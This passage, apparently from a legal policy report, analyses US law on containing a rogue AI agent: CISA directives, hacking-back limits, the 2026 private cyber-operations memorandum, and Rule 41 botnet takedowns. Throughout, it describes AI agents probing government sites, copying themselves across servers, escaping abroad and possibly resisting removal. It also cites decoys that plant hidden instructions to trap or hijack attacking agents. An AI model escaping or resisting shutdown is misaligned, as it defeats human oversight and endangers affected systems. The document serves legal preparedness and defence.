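Speed would be the main difficulty. Even the SolarWinds order gave agencies until the next day to confirm that they had disconnected Orion, and an agent could copy itself to many other machines overnight. The secretary's imminent-threat power might help by blocking the agent's traffic, but it relies on tools that filter data entering and leaving agency systems, and these would not delete a copy already running on a server inside.

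CISA could prepare for a rogue AI agent without a new law. It could use an ordinary binding directive to make each agency list its AI agents, the accounts they use and the person who can switch them off, and then test that the shutdown works. In an emergency directive, CISA would then only have to order those people to switch the agents off. It should send that order through a channel the AI cannot read, since an AI that handles an agency's email might see the message before the staff do.

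The power is much weaker when the agent is running somewhere else. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had collected public information from websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The company found no sign that they had reached nonpublic SEC data or changed anything there (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026). *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a crude, failed attempt by AI agents to hack an Education Department site and aggressive probing of other agencies' sites. It reports no case of agents obtaining nonpublic information. Reading public pages would probably not meet the "substantial threat" test, but a serious attempt to break in could.

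In either case, CISA could order the Education Department to block the agents, repair the site or take it offline, but not order the company running the agents to stop them. The statute limits emergency directives to protecting agency information and the systems that hold it, because the government is giving instructions about its own property. The directives don't cover a private company's servers unless the company runs them for an agency, so shutting down an agent there would require the company's cooperation or a different law.

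## What private firms may do, alone and under government direction

A company under attack can block an AI agent at its own firewall, but the company probably commits a federal crime if it enters the machine where the agent is running. This is called hacking back, which means entering or damaging an attacker's computers, or computers the attacker is using, without the owner's permission. Members of Congress have for years proposed legalizing it, without success. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a program in which vetted companies would hack foreign criminals under government supervision.

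### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It also forbids knowingly sending a program, code or command to intentionally damage a computer without authorization. Damage includes making data or a system less available, so switching off a server counts even if its owner can switch it back on. The law covers almost every machine connected to the internet, including machines abroad whose use affects American commerce. Unauthorized access can bring a year in prison, and intentional damage can bring ten if the losses reach $5,000. An owner who loses that much can also sue.

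A good motive does not authorize a firm to enter someone else's computer. If a thief copies a law firm's client files to a server in Ohio, the files still belong to the firm, but its technicians need permission from the server's owner to log in and get them back. In a 2012 online debate, the lawyer Stewart Baker argued that a victim's rights in its stolen data might amount to authorization, and Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, disagreed. The Justice Department's guidance is closer to Kerr's view, since it warns victims not to enter or damage other people's systems whatever their motive.

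The statute also has no exception for self-defense. A defendant could ask a court to apply a common-law defense, such as necessity or defense of property, and Eugene Volokh argued in the same debate that defense of property might work. But in 2001 the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognize a necessity defense that Congress did not write into a statute, so few companies would want to be the first to test such a defense in court.

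Congress did not explain the omission in the statute, but there is a good reason for it. Unlike someone who punches a mugger, someone who disables the computer attacking them may well harm another victim, because hackers route their attacks through machines they have already broken into. The Justice Department warns victims about this.

The act does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by a federal, state or local law enforcement agency or a US intelligence agency. Because the activity must be "lawfully authorized", this exemption gives the agency no new power, and the FBI still needs a warrant for a search if the Constitution requires one. The activity must also be the agency's own, so the exemption does not cover a company that breaks into a server on its own initiative and then gives the FBI what it found.

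The text leaves unclear whether a contractor's work counts as the agency's activity. It probably does when the agency chooses the target and directs the work, but Congress has sometimes addressed contractors explicitly, as it did for counter-drone work.

### What the 2015 act permits

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies clearer permission to defend their own networks. The act defines a defensive measure as an action, device, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected cybersecurity threat or vulnerability. A company may operate one on its own systems, or on another organization's systems with that organization's written consent, "notwithstanding any other provision of law."

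The definition excludes any measure that destroys, makes unusable, gives unauthorized access to or substantially harms a system or the information on it, unless the company operating the measure owns the system or has consent from someone entitled to give it. Congress therefore allowed companies to take strong measures on their own systems but ruled out nearly everything people mean by hacking back.

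The trigger suits a rogue AI well because the company does not have to know who, if anyone, is behind the threat. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the system's security or the information on it. Hugging Face could have relied on this permission in July 2026, a week before it learned whose agents it was fighting.

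The act's consent clause would let a cloud company that finds an AI agent on its servers give a victim's security team written consent to come in and disable it there. The clause does not require consent to come after an attack begins, so cloud companies and likely victims could sign conditional consents now, creating a private standing authorization without any new law. They would have to be careful about other customers' data on the same machines, because a server's owner may not be entitled to consent to the destruction of that data.

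The act's liability protection is narrower than its permissions. It bars lawsuits over monitoring a network and over sharing or receiving threat information, if the company follows the act's rules, but it does not mention operating a defensive measure. Suppose a retailer blocks a range of internet addresses to keep out an AI agent, and a supplier using one of those addresses cannot deliver its orders. The retailer has a strong defense to any claim that the blocking was illegal, but the supplier could still sue for breach of contract.

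The act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire within days. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and it lapsed during that fall's government shutdown. Congress revived it in November, but only through the end of January, according to Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025). More lapses and short renewals followed. The latest extension moved the end date to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

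A longer renewal depends on the annual defense bill. The House version would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to restrict the kind of activity by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that he believes has threatened free speech (see also Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The administration and 35 business groups want a simple extension. The groups told Congress that AI systems can now exploit flaws at machine speed and that defenders share information quickly only when they are sure it is legal.

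If the act lapses again, companies could still block traffic because they own the networks, but they would lose the protection for sharing warnings with each other, including an exemption from antitrust law. Anything they did under the act before it expired would stay protected.

### From blocking traffic to disabling a server

What a company may do depends mostly on where the effect occurs.

| Act | Where it takes effect | Status for a company acting alone |
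|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic, revoking passwords, closing accounts | Its own systems | Allowed |
| Setting up decoy servers or planting fake passwords | Its own systems | Allowed, with care over privacy |
| Planting a beacon that reports only the address of whoever opens a stolen file | The thief's machine, slightly | Doubtful |
| Planting text that makes an intruding AI agent stop or waste time | The machine running the agent | Doubtful |
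| Planting a beacon that searches the thief's machine | The thief's machine | Forbidden |
| Deleting stolen data | Someone else's server | Forbidden without the owner's consent |
| Disabling a hijacked server | Someone else's server | Forbidden without the owner's consent |

A decoy is a machine or file with no legitimate use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Decoys are especially useful against AI agents that try every password they find, since a single fake password can raise the alarm. Decoys are legal because the intruder comes to them. A company can still face legal trouble if its decoy records innocent people's communications or acts on the visitor's computer. After the August memorandum, the law firm Crowell & Moring advised companies in *License to Hack* to audit the decoys they already use.

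Beacons are harder to classify. The simplest kind works like the invisible image in a marketing email. When opened, the stolen document requests a picture from the victim's server, and the request reveals an internet address. Marketers do this routinely without being prosecuted, and the thief chose to take the file. But the beacon still makes another person's computer send information without the owner's permission, which is close to what the hacking law forbids. A beacon that reads the thief's directory or copies files much more clearly breaks that law. The address may also belong to another victim whose machine the thief is using, so it is better treated as a lead for police than as a target.

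AI agents have created a new case in which the law is unclear. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built decoys containing hidden instructions for an attacking AI. One version trapped the agent in a pointless task, and another tricked it into opening its own machine to the defender. The decoys worked more than 95% of the time in their tests. Getting into the machine this way is ordinary unauthorized access, even though the agent opened it, because the owner never agreed. The trap is easier to defend legally because it wastes the agent's time but leaves the machine alone. Still, a prosecutor could argue that the defender sent "information" intending to impair a program on someone else's computer. No court seems to have decided the question. Congress could settle it with one sentence, which would help more companies than a general right to hack back.

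To delete stolen data, the victim would have to enter the server that holds it, and might destroy evidence that the police or other victims need. The thief has probably made copies anyway. Deletion still appeals to many people because the data is the victim's own.

Disabling a hijacked server could do the most good and the most harm. It might stop an attack on thousands of companies at once, but it might also shut down a clinic's appointment system that runs on the same server. A company can ask the server's owner or hosting provider to disconnect it, and large providers often respond quickly. The company can also seek a court order, as Microsoft did against TrickBot. Without a court order or the cooperation of the owner or provider, it has to wait for the government to act.

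### Proposals to let victims hack back

Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have legalized many beacons outright. It would also have given victims of a persistent intrusion a defense to criminal charges if they entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or watch how the attacker worked. They could have destroyed their own stolen files but nobody else's. Before acting, they would have had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for it to acknowledge the notice, but they would not have needed its approval. The defense would not have protected them from civil lawsuits, and it would have expired after two years.

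The bill, which never left committee, was close to a standing authorization for private firms. It defined who would hold the authority, what would trigger it, which acts it would permit and when it would expire.

The best argument for it is that victims often see an attack first and can trace it while the trail is fresh. The New York Times reported in 2010 that Google's engineers had gained access to a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source of an attack on the company. On it they found signs of attacks on at least 33 other companies. If that account is right, the current law forbade an act that helped dozens of victims. The government never charged Google, so the law may mainly deter companies with cautious lawyers. Some companies also have intelligence capabilities that approach a government's, as CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* points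 out, while cybercrime costs the United States more than $20 billion a year by some estimates. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

The first objection to letting firms hack back is misattribution. Graves's bill tried to protect owners whose machines an attacker had borrowed, by denying the defense to anyone who intentionally accessed such a machine remotely. But a defender often can't tell a borrowed machine from the attacker's own until after getting in. The bill would have helped even less against a rogue AI. An AI with no property of its own would almost by definition be running on someone else's machine, so a victim could legally have traced it but rarely stopped it.

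Retaliation can also hurt bystanders. In 2006 an Israeli company, Blue Security, let its customers flood spammers' websites with automated complaints. Although the company had not broken into anyone's computer, a spammer retaliated by flooding its site with traffic. When Blue Security redirected visitors to its blog, the attack followed and knocked out a blogging service used by millions of other people. Blue Security closed within weeks.

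A second proposal would revive letters of marque. Article I of the Constitution lets Congress grant these licenses, which once allowed private ships to capture enemy vessels. American privateers last used them in the War of 1812. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced a bill to let the president license private parties to seize cybercriminals and their property abroad. Each license holder would have to post a bond.

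Supporters can point out that privateering was more carefully regulated than its reputation suggests. A privateer needed a government license and had to follow written instructions. Under the 1812 law, the owners posted a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 for a crew of more than 150, to cover damage done outside the rules. They could not keep a captured ship until a court ruled the capture lawful. A modern version could let licensed companies seize ransomware gangs' cryptocurrency and keep a share after a judge approved. It would pay for itself, and Congress would have authorized it openly.

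Paying companies from what they seize keeps the system cheap, but they will chase the richest gang they can find, which may not be the most dangerous. They would have no commercial reason to chase a rogue AI that owned nothing. Most seafaring countries gave up privateering under a declaration of 1856. The United States never signed it, but a foreign government is still unlikely to accept a US license as a defense to charges under its own hacking laws. Mistakes would also be harder to undo than they were at sea, because a court cannot restore a server's lost data the way it can return a ship.

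Of the two proposals, Graves's beacon provision has the stronger case, since a limited beacon does little harm to an innocent owner. Permission to enter or disable machines would need someone other than the victim to check the target first, and recent proposals have moved toward such a check.

### Contractors in the 2027 defense bill

The Senate's version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a pilot program for contractors to break into foreign systems for Cyber Command, using their own equipment but under the command's operational direction. They could gain and maintain access but could not disrupt or destroy anything, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026). Only uniformed personnel may now do that work, even when a contractor has supplied the hacking tools, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's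 *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). However, CSIS describes existing government contracts as covering access and effects as well as tools, so the division between contractors and uniformed personnel may be less clear in practice.

Cyber Command cannot prepare access to everything a president might want to attack. Some experts also put China's advantage in cyber personnel at ten to one. Charlie Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Breaking Defense that the pilot would let contractors use new tools without waiting for the military to buy them.

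The experts disagreed about how provocative this would be. Kurt Sanger, formerly the command's deputy general counsel, compared secret access to unlocking a door, which might be a minor trespass rather than a burglary. Herbert Lin of Stanford compared it to North Korea digging a tunnel under the border without sending any troops through. A country that finds the tunnel has to guess what it is for. Gary Brown, once the command's senior lawyer, warned that contractors working from their own equipment could become legitimate military targets.

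As of early December, the House and Senate had not yet agreed on a final bill. Even if the pilot survives, it would do little against a rogue AI, because neither contractors nor Cyber Command could prepare access to a newly rented server in advance.

### The memorandum of August 12, 2026

Trump's memorandum creates a program for participating companies to conduct surveillance and cyber effects operations against foreign criminal groups. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes it as a way for companies to respond on behalf of hacking victims. The phrase "Hack Back" in the headline could mislead a security manager, because companies would act only as the government's contractors. IANS's *When Companies Become Cyber Combatants* (2026) advises companies to tell their staff that independent hacking back is still off-limits.

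The White House's public text, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), sets out most of the process. Suppose a gang in Eastern Europe is stealing customers' passwords from an American bank. The bank can hire a participating company and give it threat information collected in the normal course of business. The company then proposes an operation to the National Coordination Center, the federal office that runs the program. Officials must confirm that the target is a foreign criminal group and check for conflicts with the work of the military, the intelligence agencies and several other departments. If the plan involves a US person or raises a constitutional question, the Justice Department reviews it, and the government must get any court approval it needs. The company may act only after it receives written approval and direction.

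Two executive directors run the program, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. Each can approve operations by their own department's people, but only after coordinating with the other. The memorandum also requires "the Program Executive Directors" to review every proposal and give written approval, which suggests that both must sign. The public text leaves unclear what happens if they disagree. The same gap led to the airspace closure near El Paso.

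Companies must pass vetting of their staff, premises, skills and record, and be re-evaluated at least once a year. The two departments may also require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. That minimum is a large sum for a start-up but a small one for a large defense contractor. The public text does not provide for any of the forfeited money to go to those harmed by mistake, such as a clinic whose server the company disabled. The 1812 privateering law was better on this point because its bonds were meant to cover the damage.

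The directors may not approve operations with "Critical Outcomes," meaning those likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. Under President Obama's 2012 directive, the decision also went to the president if an operation was likely to cause serious economic harm or damage to foreign policy. Two officials can now approve an operation that carries those risks, as long as it is unlikely to have a Critical Outcome. A classified annex, which Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) also mentions, may add limits.

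A company that finds its operation has gone beyond what the directors approved must stop, limit what it keeps or reveals about the people affected, and immediately notify the center, which tells the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples are accidentally targeting a US person, a computer in the United States, or a computer that a US person controls. The company must also give notice if it discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure or believes its own operation may cause a critical outcome.

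**Legal protection.** The memorandum requires the program to comply with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so it evidently relies on the act's exemption for law enforcement and intelligence work. Tight federal control therefore has a legal purpose, because an operation is easier to call the government's when the company makes fewer of the decisions. But a later administration or a court might read the exemption more narrowly. Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, sees the act as the main legal obstacle. CSIS reports that companies worry most about causing unintended harm, and it wants Congress to give participants blanket legal protection at first and reconsider after a year. Protecting only acts within a written approval would reassure honest companies without covering careless ones.

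**Misattribution.** The memorandum excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. CSIS takes this to forbid targeting any group linked to a state, but the text permits more than that. A gang that takes some orders from Russian intelligence and otherwise steals for itself is not wholly operated by Russia. Officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This keeps the program from stalling over every unclear case, but it also means sometimes hitting a foreign government's hackers by mistake. *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the line is especially hard to draw in Russia.

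**Escalation.** A foreign government may retaliate against the company or other American businesses. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that hostile states working with criminals could escalate their own campaigns. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) gives similar warnings. Companies have also told policymakers that they fear for their employees if the targets include Mexican drug cartels. No such operations are publicly known, so retaliation remains a prediction. CSIS suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency, which would limit the damage from early mistakes.

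The operating procedures were due within 60 days, by October 11, and no operation may go ahead without them. They were to cover the standards for companies, the handling of mistakes and the approval process. In *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expected them to clarify the program's legal framework. There is no public sign that the government has issued them, though it could have done so in secret. In *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that on October 15 the administration was still preparing to staff the program's leadership and had not settled how to pay companies or protect them. The directors must also give the White House a status report by early February 2027, but the memorandum does not require them to send it to Congress.

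### More hackers, but no advance permission

The program could give the government many more skilled people, which is useful when a few federal teams face thousands of criminals. But a participating company needs written approval before it can act under the program. Until that approval arrives, a participant that sees an attack begin has the same legal powers as any other company.

By contrast, the two directors can approve an operation without calling the White House, because the president has delegated the decision to them in advance. The memorandum shortens the chain of approval without removing it, as the 2018 delegation did for the military. It sets no deadline for a decision. CSIS warns that working out whether a gang has ties to a government could take months, by which time the opportunity may have passed.

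The public text requires the directors to approve every "package" but does not limit a package to one server or one day. They might approve a plan to disable any server that a named ransomware gang uses over the next 30 days, subject to checks on each server's location and owner. The company could then follow the gang from machine to machine without asking again, which would give it something close to a standing authorization for that month. The unpublished procedures may forbid this. If they allow it, they should at least require the company to give quick notice each time it moves to a new machine.

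The memorandum also directs the center to automate parts of the program where appropriate. Automation could speed up paperwork, such as checking a proposed target against a list of other agencies' operations. Using AI agents to carry out the attacks would be riskier. Crowell & Moring warns that such agents are more likely to exceed what the directors approved, and could cause a company to forfeit its bond very quickly. A company can meet its duty to stop only if someone notices the mistake and can still stop the tool. OpenAI had trouble with both in July.

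### Could a "foreign group" include an AI system?

The program may target only a "foreign group" that conducts cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests. That definition fits criminals who use AI well, but it is poorly suited to an AI that nobody controls.

| Situation | Could the program target it? |
|---|---|
| A gang abroad directs AI agents against American hospitals | Yes, because the agents are the gang's tools |
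| The gang loses control of the agents, which keep attacking | Doubtful |
| An American developer's agents escape to servers abroad | Almost certainly not |
| Nobody knows who is running the agents | Only once officials conclude that a foreign group is responsible |

A lawyer who wanted to include a rogue AI could argue that hundreds of agents working together are a group, since the definition does not mention human beings. But the full term is "Cyber-Enabled Transnational Criminal Organization," and a criminal organization normally has members who can commit crimes. Software cannot be charged with a crime or form the intent that most crimes require. The word "conducts" is also a problem, because the law would usually attribute the agents' acts to their operator or treat them as an accident. If an official relied on the broad reading and it proved wrong, a contractor could be criminally liable,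 because the hacking law exempts only lawfully authorized activity.

The second case in the table is closer because the gang is still a lawful target. The directors could probably approve an operation against servers it rented, even if its agents no longer obeyed it. The argument for approval gets weaker as the agents move to machines the gang never used, and weaker still once the police have arrested everyone in the gang.

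The word "foreign" would exclude many of the most likely cases, because several leading AI developers are American and a model that escapes from one of them does not become foreign by copying itself to Singapore. The memorandum also does not let officials presume that an unknown attacker is foreign; its only presumption concerns ties to a government. When Hugging Face was looking for its attacker in July, officials might reasonably have suspected a criminal gang abroad. If they had approved an operation on that basis, the contractor would have had to stop once it discovered that the machines belonged to OpenAI.

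Changing the definition would not be enough, because the duty to stop applies to any computer under the control of a US person, wherever the computer is. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centers around the world, so a contractor pursuing an AI across rented servers in Frankfurt or Tokyo could soon be operating on an American company's machines. Unless the directors had approved operating on that server, with whatever legal authority that required, the contractor would have to withdraw and report. The cloud company itself could still disconnect the server.

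## Entering computers owned by others at home

A cloud company can disconnect an AI from the company's servers, but copies may be running on hijacked computers whose owners are unaware of them. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures, so US officials generally need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter those computers, unless an emergency leaves no time to get a warrant.

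### Consent and emergencies

Consent is quickest to get when a computer has one owner who can be reached right away. A hospital that finds an AI agent on its server can give the FBI access immediately. The federal wiretap law also lets investigators read an intruder's traffic on a computer without a court order if the owner agrees and the investigators collect nobody else's messages.

Entering a rented machine is more complicated, because the customer may have rights as well as the owner. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord could not consent to a search of a tenant's house, and in 1964 that a hotel clerk could not consent for a guest. A cloud company's consent might likewise not cover a customer's files. If an AI opened the account itself with a stolen credit card, there may be no customer with rights to protect. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that a man who had obtained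 a laptop by credit card fraud had no reasonable expectation of privacy in it.

Asking thousands of owners to clean their own computers works only in part. In 2011 the FBI gave internet providers the addresses of computers infected with malware called Coreflood, and the providers passed on warnings and removal tools. *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (Edgar, 2024) reports that the number of infected American machines fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. That was a good result against ordinary malware, but leaving that many copies of a rogue AI running would be a serious problem.

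In an emergency, officers can act without a warrant if they reasonably believe that someone is seriously hurt or about to be. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Case v. Montana* in January 2026 that they do not need probable cause, the standard for a warrant. This permission ends when the danger does. Firefighters may enter a burning building and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause, but the Court held in 1978 that investigators who come back later need consent or a warrant. If an AI were interfering with ventilators, the FBI could probably enter the server it was using immediately. Once the ventilators were safe, the FBI would need a warrant to search the rest of the disk.

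The case for skipping the warrant would be weaker if the AI were only copying itself. Judges can now approve warrants by telephone, and the Supreme Court said in a 2013 drunk-driving case that faster warrants count against a claim that police had no time to get one.

### The 2016 change to Rule 41

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. Until December 2016, a magistrate judge could usually approve a search only within the judge's own district, one of 94. In 2013 a magistrate judge refused to let the FBI hack a computer whose location it did not know, partly because of this limit, according to Lerner (2016). The Justice Department soon proposed an amendment. It argued that a large botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control) might require action in every district, and that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants would be impossible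 in practice.

Under the amended rule, one judge can approve remote access to computers in many districts if somebody has used technology to hide where the computers are, or if the investigation concerns criminal damage to computers in five or more districts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) describes the remaining steps. An agent swears to facts showing probable cause. This means a fair probability, which can be less than "more likely than not." The judge must issue the warrant if the facts meet that standard. Agents normally have 14 days to carry it out, and may work at night if they show good cause. They must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt, by email if necessary. A judge can delay this notice, usually for up to 30 days, if notice might lead someone to destroy evidence or otherwise endanger the investigation.

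The rule suits an AI on hijacked machines better than one on rented machines. Installing unauthorized software counts as damage because it impairs the machine's integrity, but an AI that pays to rent a server has not damaged it. Prosecutors would need an ordinary warrant in the data center's district to reach a rented server, unless the AI had hidden its location.

A harder problem is that the rule requires a criminal investigation, and the hacking law punishes people who act intentionally. Investigators could reasonably suspect human hackers at first, but if they later established that no person had meant the AI to break in, the basis for further warrants would become doubtful. A drafter could avoid this by letting judges approve removal whenever software is running on a machine without its owner's permission, whether or not anyone committed a crime.

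### What the FBI changed on people's machines

In April 2021 the FBI used the rule to remove web shells, small programs that hackers had left on Microsoft Exchange email servers to get back in. Many owners had already removed theirs, but hundreds of shells remained. According to the affidavit attached to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), agents would enter each shell's password, copy the shell as evidence and tell the server to delete it. The agents did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware, as the Justice Department (2021) acknowledged, so an owner who did nothing more could be hacked again.

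In December 2023 the FBI used the rule to clean old home and office routers that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, were using to disguise attacks on American infrastructure. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* proposed sending commands through the malware's own communication system. Uninfected routers would ignore them. The commands deleted the malware and blocked the hackers' traffic. Owners could undo the changes by restarting the router. But restarting also left it open to reinfection, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding the botnet with old Cisco and Netgear routers.

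The French police had gained access to the server that controlled PlugX, malware that spreads on USB drives. The FBI worked with them to send infected American computers the malware's built-in self-delete command. An infected USB drive could presumably infect a computer again, but the new copy would connect to the server the police had taken over.

At least two more removals took place in 2026. In Operation Masquerade, the FBI reset TP-Link routers that Russian military intelligence had altered to send people to fake login pages. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* put the number of routers in the thousands, though the Justice Department gave no American total. In November, the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced the removal of malware that criminals had used to prepare ransomware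 attacks.

| Operation | Machines cleaned | Timing | How owners heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Hundreds of servers | Access allowed from April 9, 2021; finished by April 13 | FBI email, directly or through their provider |
| Volt Typhoon | Hundreds of routers | Application sworn December 6, 2023; operation that month; announced January 31, 2024 | FBI notices, some through internet providers |
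| PlugX | About 4,258 US computers and networks | First warrant August 28, 2024; last expired January 3, 2025 | Through internet providers |
| Masquerade | Routers in more than 23 states | Announced April 7, 2026 | Through internet providers |
| Gootloader | More than 100 servers | Announced November 12, 2026 | With help from the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation |

The Justice Department does not seem to have published counts of machines that hackers later reinfected, so the lasting benefit is hard to measure. The FBI tested its commands beforehand and reported no harm to the machines' normal functions. This is encouraging, though the FBI was reporting on its own operations.

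These methods worked because the malware accepted commands or the hackers had left a password-protected backdoor. A rogue AI may have neither weakness, unless its developer built in a shutdown command that still works. It may also try to block the operation. In 2024 the operators of a Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices tried to stop the FBI's action and failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

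Officials can sometimes disrupt a botnet without entering victims' machines. In March 2026 investigators seized rented servers and web domains behind four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). In the operation against Sality, a botnet whose machines passed commands to each other, the security company CrowdStrike diverted their traffic while governments seized domains. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* mentions no warrant to enter victims' computers. As with TrickBot, these methods would help less against an AI that needs no controller.

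### Could a judge issue a standing warrant?

The PlugX operation came closest to a standing authorization against a named piece of software, which lasted about four months with a judge checking every two weeks. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* asked for another 14 days after judges had reissued the original warrant on a rolling basis since August. The warrant covered any computer in the United States infected with one version of PlugX, including machines that nobody had yet identified. Agents would recognize an infected computer when it contacted a particular server.

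The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to "particularly" describe the place to search and the things to seize. The Federalist Society's *Amendments to Federal Criminal Rule 41 Address Venue, Not Hacking Powers* discusses critics' objection that officials cannot describe a computer without knowing where it is. The Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2015), which drafted the amendment, left the question to the courts. The Exchange warrant partly answered the objection by listing the web address of every shell. The PlugX warrant described only the infection and how agents would find it.

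A 1984 Supreme Court decision helps the government. Police tracking a can of ether with a hidden device argued that they could not describe in advance the places it would go. The Court answered that a warrant could describe the object, the circumstances and the length of the surveillance. By the same reasoning, a warrant could describe an escaped AI by the files it installs and the servers it contacts. If anyone may download the model, a description based on its weights alone would be too broad.

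A warrant issued before any escape is much less likely to be valid. In 2006 the Supreme Court allowed warrants that take effect only when a future event happens, but the judge must find probable cause to believe that the event will happen. In ordinary circumstances, officials could show this for few developers' models. Rule 41's multi-district provision also applies only to machines that someone has already damaged. Officials can still draft an affidavit in advance, with blanks for the facts, and agree on a way to reach a judge at night.

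Scholars disagree about whether removal needs a warrant. Zeitlin argued in *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment* (2015) that owners have no property interest in malware, so deleting it seizes nothing of theirs, and that sending a command is a search only if it returns information. Jonathan Mayer argues in *Government Hacking* that government hacking is inherently a search. The FBI has taken the safer course and asked for warrants. It should do the same with a rogue AI, because agents would probably need information from the machine to find the software, and a stolen model's weights still belong to its developer.

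Edgar accepts that the botnet removals did good but thinks warrants are the wrong tool. A single judge hears only the government's side and rules on probable cause, without having to ask whether the plan might break thousands of machines. The same theory could let officials delete other software that a prosecutor considers criminal, such as file-sharing programs. Edgar wants Congress to pass a separate law for removing malware from hijacked devices. Under that law, operations could not interfere with a device's normal functions or copy other data, courts could get independent technical advice, and the government would have to report mistakes to the court. Such a law would be a better foundation for action against a rogue AI than another expansion of Rule 41. Technical review could delay an urgent operation, so experts should examine removal tools before an emergency wherever possible.

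### Surveillance first, court approval later

Congress already lets officials begin some surveillance in an emergency and go to court afterward.

| Power | Emergency that allows it | Who approves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act: contents of messages | Immediate danger of death or serious injury, or certain conspiracies | An officer designated by a top Justice Department official or a state's chief prosecutor | Apply to a court within 48 hours |
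| Pen/Trap Statute: addresses and routing data | The dangers above, an immediate threat to national security, or an ongoing attack on a computer that is a serious crime | An officer designated by a senior Justice Department official or a state's chief prosecutor | Get a court order within 48 hours |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | An urgent need for intelligence on a foreign power or its agent | The attorney general, who must tell a judge at the time | Apply to the court within seven days |

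The Pen/Trap power is the most useful against a rogue AI because an attack on a computer is enough to invoke it, even if nobody is in physical danger. It could show which machines the AI was contacting, but not what it was sending. The foreign intelligence power, like section 1642, would not apply if the AI wasn't acting for a government or other foreign power.

None of these powers lets officials delete or disconnect anything. Congress could add such a power with the same 48-hour deadline, but it should cover only steps that officials could reverse if the judge later disapproved.

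### Why the FBI and not Cyber Command

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed services to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Exceptions include the military's counter-drone statute and provisions for emergencies involving nuclear materials and chemical or biological weapons. The act does not apply to the National Guard under a governor's command. It also does not stop the Pentagon's civilian investigators, who carried out the March 2026 server seizures, from executing warrants.

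The best-known exception, the Insurrection Act, lets the president use troops against rebellion and some kinds of domestic violence. To use it, the president must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to "disperse and retire peaceably to their abodes." Congress plainly wrote the law for crowds of people, though a lawyer could try to stretch it to cover software.

Government lawyers might argue that disabling a rogue AI is national defense rather than law enforcement. The argument is strong when the AI is attacking a military network but weak when it is stealing money from a bank in Ohio. Even if the argument succeeded, the Fourth Amendment and the hacking law would still apply. It would be safer to use the statutes that let the military lend equipment and expert advice to civilian police. Cyber Command could study the AI and help build a removal tool, and the FBI would get the warrant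 and send the commands.

### Five thousand machines in 30 districts

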